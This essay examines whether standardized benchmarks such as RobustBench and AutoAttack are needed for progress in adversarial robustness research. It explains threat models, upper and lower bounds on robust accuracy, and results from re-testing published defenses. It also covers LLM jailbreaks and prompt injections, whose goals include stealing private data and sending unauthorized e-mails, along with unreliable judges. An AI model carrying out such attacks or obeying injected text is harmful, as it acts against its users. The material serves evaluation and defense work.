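# Are standardized benchmarks necessary for cumulative progress in robustness research?

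## How robustness is measured and what a standardized benchmark fixes

Robustness research in machine learning is about models that keep working when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. A defense is a method for making a model harder to fool. Researchers usually test a new defense by attacking their own model and reporting how often it still gives the right answer. Suppose two papers each claim a robust defense, and under attack one model labels 40% of the test images correctly and the other 30%. These percentages do not show which defense is better, or whether either works, because each depends on how hard the researchers tried to break their own model.

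A standardized benchmark is one way to make results from different groups comparable. It fixes the task, the attacker's powers, the metric and usually the attack itself. Researchers disagree about whether the field can build on its own results without such benchmarks, and the disagreement starts from limits on what anyone can measure.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification, where researchers showed in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make an accurate model give a wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to force an error. An attacker with the model's parameters can find one by optimization. She computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, nudges every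 pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats, sometimes for a thousand steps.

No model withstands an attacker who may do anything, since such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because a claim without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Critics have to keep to the threat model too. Defeating a defense with a kind of change it was not claimed to withstand may be a valuable result, but it does not refute the claim.

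The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as when a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program harmless. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores or just its final answer.

For images, the attacker is usually limited in how large a change they can make. The most common limit, written ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), caps the change to any single pixel value. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the picture by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A person would still see the same object, so the correct label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit for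 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Real attackers don't have to keep to it. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to work with and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. For n test images x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, a classifier f and a size limit ε, this means:

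robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Robustness is hard to measure exactly because the network must be checked on every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can take 17 values (up to 8 steps up, up to 8 down, or no change), the count of permitted images has more than 3,700 digits, which is far too many to test. The exact calculation is NP-hard: computer scientists know of no method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and they strongly doubt that one exists. Croce and colleagues note that this holds even for networks with a single layer.

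*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) mentions an exact verifier that can take several hours to check one input to a network of 300 neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for one way of measuring the size of a change, finding an approximate answer with a guarantee is also hard in general. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise to the parameters does not eliminate the hard cases in general, as it would if they were only rare arrangements of parameters.

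So researchers attack the model instead. An attack can prove that an image is not robust by finding a permitted change that flips the label, but it can't prove that an image is robust, because it may have missed such a change. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones plus an unknown number of others, which makes accuracy under attack an upper bound on robust accuracy.

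Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of 100 test images when there is no attack. Under attack A it still gets 40 right, and a paper that stopped there would report a robust accuracy of 40%. Under a stronger attack, B, it gets only 25 right, so its robust accuracy is at most 25%, and the figure from attack A was an overestimate by at least 15 points. Combining the two results can lower the bound further without any new attack. If A broke three of the 25 images that B did not, the model labels only 22 correctly under both attacks, and 22% is the number to report. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way, image by image over all attacks, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

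If the paper reporting 40% used attack A and the paper reporting 30% used attack B, the defense with the lower number may well be the better one. Carlini and colleagues argue that comparing two defenses on different attacks is not useful. Running the same attack on both removes that problem, but a deeper one remains, because each score is only an upper bound on the defense's robustness and one bound may be much looser than the other. Some defenses, often by accident, spoil the gradients that a standard attack uses to choose which way to change each pixel. The attack then fails to find harmful changes, even though they are as plentiful as before, and the defense gets a high score.

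In certification, a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change can flip an image's label. The share of images with both a correct label and a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The faster methods get their proofs by overestimating what the attacker can do. Interval bound propagation, for instance, replaces each pixel value with the range of values it could take and pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The ranges widen at each step and come to include outputs that no permitted input could produce. If the correct label still scores highest for every output in the final ranges, the image is proven robust. If it does not, the image may still be robust, and *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) warns that such methods can fail to certify many robust images.

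How loose the lower bound is depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both bounds for two CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The first, trained on attacked images as is usual, keeps 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. However, the verifier could not finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so as far as anyone has proved, the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and 42%. The second, trained with certification in mind, has 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% with proof, a gap of less than one point. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on unmodified images, 53.69% against the first model's 73.55%. The first model scores about five points higher under attack, but the proofs cannot confirm that it is more robust.

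The two bounds can also be checked against each other. If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy, there is a mistake somewhere. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack to test its certificates this way.

Some papers reverse the terms "upper bound" and "lower bound". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) bounds the worst damage an attacker can do rather than the accuracy that remains, so an attack gives a lower bound (the damage is at least this bad) and a certificate gives an upper bound.

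### Language models: success rates and judges

The same logic applies to language models, but nearly every part of the measurement is less exact. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model act against its user's wishes. It usually comes from a third party. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives stealing private data and sending unauthorized e-mails as examples of an injection's purpose.

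Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), where a low number is good for the defender. ASR can mean either the share of attempts that succeed, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it, or the share of test cases, such as harmful requests, in which the attacker reaches the goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the way of counting. If one attempt at a request works with probability p, at least one of K attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has an ASR of 1% per attempt, but the attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number in one published comparison that the paper examines.

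Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. With an image classifier it is enough to compare two labels. A language model may refuse, or agree in tone and then give an answer that is wrong and useless, and Schwinn and colleagues add that human raters disagree about what is harmful in the first place. Most evaluations hand the decision to a judge, a program (usually another language model) that reads the output and returns yes or no. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes pass straight into the result. For a test with one attempt per request, the average measured rate is:

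measured ASR = hit rate × true ASR + false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR)

A judge's hit rate is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each of which fails against half of the attacks, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge's errors lean towards missed successes on one system and false alarms on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, and a reader would conclude that the first system is clearly safer.

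A correctly run attack on an image classifier can only overestimate a defense's robustness. When a judge scores the attacks, the result can also underestimate it, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is not a guaranteed lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited a weakness in the scoring.

Size limits mostly disappear as well. Jailbreak tests tend not to limit what the attacker may write, and there is no agreed measure of distance between texts that captures their meaning, so it is unclear which inputs the word "every" covers in the definition of robust accuracy. Certification was already hard for small image networks. Schwinn and colleagues see major obstacles to it for language models, and take this as a reason to care even more about the reliability of attack-based tests.

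### What a benchmark can fix

A benchmark takes some of these choices out of the hands of the people who propose defenses. There are seven it can fix.

| Choice | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign one of ten labels | Refuse harmful requests, or finish a user's job despite planted instructions |
| Data | A set of test images | A list of harmful requests, or of user tasks paired with attacker goals |
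| Threat model | White-box access, every pixel value within 8/255 | Who writes the hostile text, where it may appear, and what the attacker can see of the model |
| Attack | An algorithm with set options | An algorithm, or a file of attack texts |
| Attack budget | Optimization steps and restarts | Queries to the model, attempts per request |
| Metric | Accuracy after the worst attack on each image | ASR per attempt or per test case |
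| Judge | A comparison of labels | A particular model and version, with its grading instructions |

A benchmark need not fix all seven. It can, for instance, fix the task, the data and the judge and leave the attack open. Fixing the attack budget is awkward. A cap on steps limits the computation a test needs and keeps its results comparable, but as Carlini and colleagues observe, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of optimization and not 1,000.

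The attack row covers two different practices. A fixed attack procedure is an algorithm with frozen settings that the tester runs afresh on each model. AutoAttack, for example, computes new changes to every image from the responses of the network under test. Fixed attack inputs are a stored set of texts or images that the tester replays unchanged against every model. For language models, this set is often a file of jailbreaks that worked on an earlier system.

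Stored inputs are easier to criticize than attack procedures, because a developer can train on them or filter them out. The score is then little evidence about any other attack, which is an instance of the Goodhart effect, where a measure loses its value as evidence once people optimize for it. Developers can't memorize the output of a procedure that generates attacks against the model under test, since that output doesn't exist until the model does. A procedure can still fail on a new defense, because its designers tuned it on the defenses they knew. Defenses that spoil gradients are the standard example. For language models, Nasr and colleagues reject both stored prompts and generic attack algorithms run on small computing budgets. Their objection seems stronger against the prompts, which aren't adapted to the model under test.

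Neither practice is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines as an attack constructed after a defense is complete, with knowledge of how the defense works and no restriction except the threat model.

The demand for adaptive attacks comes from computer security and rests on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy captures it. Petitcolas gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, where security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge, since a leaked key is easier to replace than a whole design. For machine learning this means that a defense has to hold against people who have studied it, so Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient". Schwinn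 and colleagues accept the same principle and favour white-box testing because of it. But they blame the past decade's failed defenses largely on a neglect of rigorous, standardized evaluation, and they want leaderboards and common benchmarks so that others can reproduce and compare results. Supporters of each practice acknowledge its drawbacks. Croce and colleagues, who run a shared attack on every entry, invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks because the shared one may overestimate robustness. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defenses adaptively using the original papers' differing tests, caution that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

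## The case for shared tests as an argument

Advocates of benchmarks argue that the field needs shared tests because readers cannot compare scores when each group attacks its own model. Each group also chooses its own attack and has an incentive to choose a weak one. Outsiders seldom repeat the tests, so errors stay in the literature, and people who want to build on earlier work do not know which of it to trust.

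The argument that shared tests are necessary also depends on the premise that nothing else would correct the errors. This premise is the weakest part of the argument. The other steps have fairly good support, at least for image classifiers.

### How errors get in and stay

Researchers can test their own defenses too gently without being dishonest. A researcher who attacks her own model and gets a low score keeps working on the defense, but if the score is high, she has a result and little reason to go on trying to lower it. Croce and colleagues note that an attack with a badly chosen step size or number of iterations can make a model look more robust than it is.

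Competition for publication favours the largest errors. Suppose twenty groups each develop a defense with a true robust accuracy of 30%, and each group's attacks overestimate it by a different whole number of percentage points, from 1 to 20. If a conference accepts the five papers with the highest scores, it selects the five least accurate evaluations, and the published figures run from 46% to 50%.

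Outsiders could correct this by attacking published defenses themselves, and the website RobustML relied on them to do so. It collected authors' claims about their defenses and other people's evaluations, but ran no attacks itself. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field. Tailoring an attack to one defense takes a lot of time, and breaking a defense that few people use probably brings little recognition. Schwinn and colleagues also consider third-party testing of language models unlikely.

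More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had been published by the time RobustBench appeared, and RobustBench argued that it was often unclear which defenses worked and which only defeated the usual attacks. A group that chose to build on the defense with the highest reported robustness could easily pick the one with the weakest evaluation.

But Croce and colleagues mention two defenses, one by Madry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, that the field had widely accepted before the leaderboard existed because they had withstood many thorough evaluations. People who invented new attacks routinely tried them on these two. So the field had something to build on without an official test. Croce and colleagues argue, however, that two models per dataset are too few to test attacks on, and that some attacks may have become overfitted to them. That is a good reason to want a leaderboard,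 but it doesn't show that progress couldn't accumulate without one.

### The common task framework

Machine learning as a whole went through a similar crisis of trust much earlier. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recall in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Promises like this came to little, and DARPA, the American defense research agency that funded much of the work, had to find out whether the field had made any progress. In the 1980s it adopted what became known as the common task framework. Every group worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the organizers scored the results on data the groups had not seen.

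Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of the benchmarks that grew out of this: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The practice also spread outside DARPA's programmes. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, as Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht describe in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Researchers could then rank learning algorithms by their results on the same test data.

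The statistician David Donoho has made the most ambitious general case for shared tests. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he called the common task framework the idea from machine learning that statisticians' training most neglected. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he went further and credited the recent progress in AI to "frictionless reproducibility", where a researcher can rerun and modify someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. This requires researchers to share data, share code that others can run, and compete on challenges with a fixed metric and a leaderboard.

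He tests the claim by removing one practice at a time. In clinical research, only a few people may see the patient records, so others can read about a method but can't rerun it on the same data. Entrants in the million-dollar Netflix contest generally did not share their code, so the public learned who had won but couldn't build on the work. If researchers share data and code but have no challenge, anyone can reproduce an analysis, but there is no common task to improve on.

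This last case matters most for robustness, because researchers could publish every model and every line of code and still have no common test. Donoho says he came to see challenges as essential, against his own inclinations, because a challenge turns a vague problem into a defined one, attracts competitors, and reduces a contribution to a single number that other people want to reproduce and beat. Without a challenge, fewer researchers would take part, and doubts about what each reported result meant would discourage the rest. Private tests create very similar doubts about defenses.

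Donoho's claim that AI could not otherwise have advanced so far in a decade is counterfactual, and he presents it as his opinion. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning might have taken many more years to be accepted without benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while Kyunghyun Cho sees nothing special in academic benchmarking. Cho thinks researchers could evaluate their work much better if they cared less about how many papers they publish.

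Besides contests, Donoho relies on other researchers to analyze the winning methods and see which advances are real. When the leading entries are close, a set of random tweaks can win by luck, and if the winners keep their methods secret, nobody else can check whether that happened.

Moritz Hardt's case for benchmarks is narrower and more directly relevant to comparing defenses. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the familiar criticisms: benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and lead people to overfit. In an essay of the same title, he accepts them all and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory requires keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and reused it for years. A model's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over even to a similar one, but the ranking of models mostly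 does.

*ImageNot* (2024) provides the most striking evidence. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size but deliberately differs in other respects, yet the main ImageNet-era models kept the same ranking when researchers trained them on it from scratch. In his essay, Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. *Position* (2026), which calls for research centred on ideas and experiments tailored to them, cites contrary findings, including that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Hardt does not expect rankings to stay as stable for language models, whose training data nobody outside the company can check.

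If rankings were equally stable in robustness research, it would matter much less that attacks only give upper bounds, because a leaderboard could overstate every score and still put the best defense first. There is reason to doubt that they are, because attacks don't meet the conditions Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for a benchmark score to be a valid estimate of a model's error on new data. The evaluation data must be independent of the models, and the examples must be independent draws from one distribution and numerous enough. An attack computes its inputs from the model under test and looks for the worst case rather than the average. The design of a defense affects how well the attack works, whereas a photograph in ImageNet stays the same whichever model labels it.

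### When the better defense ranks first

A small model makes the problem easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let r be a defense's true robust accuracy in percent, and let g be the attack's shortfall, the percentage of images that a permitted change could break but that the attack fails to break. The reported robustness is then

u = r + g, with g ≥ 0

Suppose defense A is truly better than defense B. A ranks first if r_A + g_A is greater than r_B + g_B, which is the same as

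r_A − r_B > g_B − g_A

So A's true lead has to be larger than the extra boost that B's score gets from the attack's failures. Suppose A's true robust accuracy is 45% and B's is 30%, a lead of 15 points.

| Test | Reported for A | Reported for B | Shortfall for A | Shortfall for B | Difference in shortfall | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's private attack | 48 | 60 | 3 | 30 | 27 | B |
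| A good shared attack | 47 | 33 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| A shared attack that B happens to defeat | 47 | 65 | 2 | 35 | 33 | B |

With private attacks, B, the worse defense, wins by 12 points because A was tested thoroughly and B was not. A good shared attack ranks the two correctly. But if B happens to defeat the shared attack, for instance by spoiling the gradients that the attack follows, B wins by 18 points, a larger error than under private testing. Rerunning the test won't reveal the error, because everyone will get the same 65%.

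The condition requires only that the two shortfalls not differ by too much. They can differ because some authors try harder than others or because a particular defense interferes with a particular attack, and sharing the attack removes only the first cause. Private attacks can also satisfy the condition. If both groups had tested hard and fallen short by 5 and 8 points, they would have reported 50% and 38%, in the right order.

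The premise that private results cannot be compared is therefore a little too strong. Private results may well be in the right order, but readers can't tell, because they can't determine g from a published score. With a shared attack they still can't determine g, but they can rule out unequal effort as the explanation for a gap between scores.

The condition also becomes harder to satisfy as defenses improve and the gaps between them shrink. Croce and colleagues show an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in which the top two entries had best known robust accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%. If their true robustness is that close, a difference in shortfall of less than one point could reverse their order.

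In some cases, a proof can show which of two models is more robust without a shared attack. Suppose a verifier certifies that model A's robust accuracy is at least 35%, and some attack lowers model B's to 33%. Then A is better, since its lower bound is above B's upper bound, and it doesn't matter who ran the attack on B. The two groups still need the same test images and the same limit on pixel changes. Of the things a benchmark can fix, the task and the threat model seem indispensable for comparison, while the attack is one way to get the bounds. It is the most practical way for now, because researchers can certify few strong models.

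The arithmetic is the same for language models, except that a judge's mistakes can raise or lower a score, so g may be negative. People who propose a new attack also stand to gain from a weak measurement, because they want a high success rate, just as people who propose a defense want a low one.

### The argument applied to language models

Schwinn and colleagues make the fullest recent case for shared tests in a February 2025 paper. They warn that research on language models is about to repeat the lost decade of research on image classifiers, and they complain that results are hard to measure, reproduce and compare.

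Measurement depends on judges, and later work from the same group suggests that they are even less reliable than they seemed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges often performed little better than chance. They had agreed well with humans in earlier validation studies, but they become less reliable when attacks distort a model's output or when models differ in style. Many attacks also owed part of their reported success to the judges' errors rather than to harmful output.

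A company can change or withdraw the model behind its public interface, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. If researchers do not release the code for an attack, others who try to reproduce it have to guess at the details. Results are also hard to compare when groups choose different harmful requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

The remedies that Schwinn and colleagues propose mostly make the problem smaller. They want datasets limited to behaviours that people can judge consistently. The judge audit provides something similar in ReliableBench, a set of behaviours on which judgments are more consistent. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest proxy objectives, which replace the real goal with one that is easy to check. For instance, a developer might give a model a secret key and train it never to reveal the key. A short program can then search the output for the key, so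 nobody has to decide what counts as harmful when the leak is plain.

Their other proposals concern how researchers work. They favour community-maintained leaderboards and open models, which anyone can download, attack with full knowledge and test again years later. They also want peer reviewers to discourage papers that present an attack without open code. This last idea seems promising because it directly changes researchers' incentives, doesn't depend on volunteers and requires little extra work from those who publish attacks.

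Narrow datasets and proxy objectives reduce the judge's part of the error, and a leaderboard evens out the effort. Open code and models make it easier to discover that a score is too high. But a new defense can still defeat the leaderboard's attack by accident, as B does in the last row of the table, so someone has to look for a better attack.

Schwinn and colleagues raise two objections to their own programme. One is that simplified problems are far from the threats people care about. A filter that deletes the key from every output would do very well on the hidden-key test but wouldn't stop a model from helping with a crime. Tests that use small pixel changes are usually defended on the grounds that a model that fails against a weak attacker will also fail against a real one. That defense doesn't transfer well to the hidden-key test, which changes the task as well as the attacker's powers.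 Developers train their models heavily to refuse harmful requests but may have spent no effort on training them to keep keys secret, so a model could fail the test and still do fairly well on the real task. Either result is weak evidence about the real task unless someone shows that the two abilities are correlated.

Their other objection is that capabilities change quickly. By the time researchers make progress on a simple test, people may use the models in ways that the test does not cover. A benchmark of chat answers, for example, leaves out what can go wrong when a model reads web pages and sends e-mail. This is a serious objection, but it applies to any slow research programme, including one that builds a new attack by hand for every defense.

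The paper also promised a retrospective, which does not seem to have appeared. The group has instead produced the judge audit and, with others, *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox for robustness research on language models. A retrospective would have been valuable because the record of failed defenses fits two explanations. Bad tests may have hidden good ideas among the bad ones, in which case standardized evaluation would have brought real progress. Or there may have been hardly any good ideas to find, and better tests would only have exposed the failures sooner. That would still have prevented a lot of wasted work, but it is a smaller benefit than advocates have in mind.

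### Useful, necessary or sufficient

People who argue about benchmarks often switch between claiming that shared tests are useful, sufficient, or necessary, though each claim needs different evidence.

To show that shared tests are useful, one would have to show that they help researchers find errors sooner or choose better work to build on. The obvious experiment is to run one attack on many published defenses and see whether the scores fall and the ranking changes. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave lower scores than those published for almost all the models they tested, which is strong initial evidence.

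The benefits also have to outweigh the costs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks create a scientific monoculture. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, they argue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Robustness research has a similar cost, because RobustBench does not accept defenses that make random choices, which its standard attack can't measure reliably, so even a good one would not be ranked.

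Sufficiency is a much stronger claim. It would mean that a high place on the leaderboard is enough to establish that a defense works. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the logic of such inferences in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the set of measured scores for the models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that make the step valid. If the conclusion is that one defense is better than another, A has to include the ranking condition. If it is that a defense has 60% robust accuracy, A has to include the assumption that the attack's shortfall is close to zero. The scores can't establish either assumption, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a certificate or a determined attacker who knows the defense and still fails to lower its score. A single highly ranked defense that collapses under such an attack refutes the claim for that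 test. Few people defend the claim, and the RobustBench paper doesn't defend it either.

The title of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues says that the field "requires" more measurable objectives, which is a claim of necessity. Read strictly, it means that cumulative progress is impossible without shared tests, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The two defenses that researchers had accepted before the leaderboard come close to being a counterexample.

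A weaker claim is that progress would be much slower without shared tests, which Donoho believes about machine learning in general. Showing this would require comparing similar fields with and without benchmarks, or one field before and after it adopted them, and separating the effect of the tests from everything else that changed. That is hard for the period Donoho describes. By his rough estimate, the world's computing budget has grown about 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and companies spent billions on deep learning.

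Anyone who argues that standardized benchmarks are necessary also has to show that other remedies would fail. Journals could require a serious adaptive attack and released code before publishing a defense. Researchers could follow *Position* and design an experiment around each idea to find out why a defense should work and when it stops working. Cryptographers choose standard ciphers through open contests in which rivals attack each other's designs, without a fixed attack.

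These remedies still assume that everyone agrees on what the attacker may do. Without a common threat model, one group's success has no bearing on another group's claim, and it is hard to see how results could accumulate. The case for requiring a fixed attack as well is much weaker and depends on how much a fixed attack has caught that authors and volunteers missed.

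## Evidence from re-testing published defenses with one fixed attack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same attack on 49 networks from recent papers, without adjusting it to any of them. For 48 of the networks, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported.

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defenses poorly. They attributed this to the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense, and they built AutoAttack to be such a test.

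### How AutoAttack works

Most papers had tested their defenses with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels to increase the network's error, or loss, and moves any value that leaves the permitted range back to its edge. The tester has to choose the step size, which is how far each pixel moves at a time. The attack keeps jumping over the harmful changes if the steps are too large, and settles on the nearest weak spot, even if there is a better one, if they are too small. Extra steps don't help much because the loss usually stops rising after a few of them, so a paper that reports running 1,000 steps has given little evidence that its attack was strong.

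The choice of step size can decide whether an attack confirms a defense's claimed accuracy. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on a CIFAR-10 network whose original paper claimed 58.6% accuracy under attack, and left everything else the same. The network kept 61.40% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the perturbation size limit, 53.79% with a quarter of the limit, and 38.23% with twice the limit. Researchers couldn't have solved this by agreeing on the largest step, because it makes the attack weaker on most networks. On another network, the largest step left 17.23% accuracy, while a quarter of the limit left 5.96%.

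Auto-PGD (APGD), the main component of AutoAttack, sets its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It searches widely at first and more finely later. The first steps are twice the limit on the perturbation, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It also does this if it did not halve the step size at the last check and has found no better image since.

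On average, APGD is only slightly stronger than PGD with a well-chosen step size. With the usual loss, the PGD setting that did best most often left an average accuracy of 54.84% across 43 networks, and APGD left 54.00%. The larger benefit of APGD is that researchers don't have to choose a step size. Those who want a high score therefore can't leave it, perhaps without noticing, at a value that weakens the attack.

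The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes a separate problem. It depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and if the network is extremely confident, the computer rounds that probability to 1 and the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

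DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 5 and two wrong ones score 4 and 1, DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 if every score is 1,000 times larger. Croce and Hein tested one network with 81.30% accuracy on unmodified images. Under PGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy was 78.94% at every step size they tried. When PGD used DLR instead, the most effective setting reduced accuracy to 44.45%.

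AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks that work differently.

| Attack | What it uses | What it looks for | Networks on which it alone beat the claim (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Any wrong label within the size limit | 21 |
| APGD with DLR | Gradients | Each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn | 45 |
| FAB | Gradients | The smallest change that produces a wrong label | 39 |
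| Square Attack | Output scores only | Any wrong label, by random search with up to 5,000 queries | 17 |

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and the reported accuracy is the share of images that survive all four. The settings are the same for every network and dataset. Using different attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On one network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. On a k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no harmful changes, while Square Attack lowered accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. This defense makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide, but Square Attack does not need them.

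### What the re-test found

Under AutoAttack, 13 of the 49 networks scored more than 10 percentage points below their claimed accuracy, and eight scored more than 30 points below. The largest drop, from 64.25% to zero, was for a network tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein had to retrain that network from its authors' code, so it may have differed from the original. The next largest drop, from 66.9% to 26.93%, was for a network its authors had released.

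The networks fall into two fairly distinct groups. Of the 49, 36 lost less than 10 points and eleven lost 23 or more, with only two between 10 and 20. The median drop, calculated from the published results, is 3.9 points. Most authors had therefore run a reasonable test that a better attack could improve slightly, but about a quarter had missed many or most of the harmful changes.

The errors also put the wrong defenses on top. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at the usual limit of 8/255. These are the five with the highest claims:

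| Defense | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |

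A researcher looking to build on the best published defense would have had a one-in-five chance of picking a good one from this list. Seven of the 25 networks had higher reported robust accuracy than the widely accepted defense by Madry and colleagues but scored below it when re-tested.

Errors of less than five points were also enough to reverse the order of three of the best networks. They had claimed 58%, 57.4% and 56.3%, but scored 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03% under AutoAttack. The new order isn't certain either, since these scores are still upper bounds, but testing all three with equal effort is a better basis for ranking them than letting authors choose how to test their own networks.

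The single exception supports the explanation that effort made the difference. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.81%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%. The original evaluation ran PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, which took much more computation than AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on defenses that make random choices, and all nine scores were lower than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points. This is weaker evidence for a fixed test because they had to change the attack, for instance by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and they left out FAB.

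### What the scores establish

The result is strong evidence that authors could have detected many of the errors with a standard test. AutoAttack needs about as much computation as the original papers used on average, so a lack of computing power does not explain the difference. Running the test also required no insight into how any particular defense worked.

However, the 48 out of 49 isn't a fair estimate of AutoAttack's success rate on new defenses. Croce and Hein did not tune the attack for each network, but they chose the versions of APGD and FAB that try particular wrong labels after comparing them with the simpler versions on largely the same networks. This choice probably made little difference to the largest drops, which were much bigger than the usual difference between the versions.

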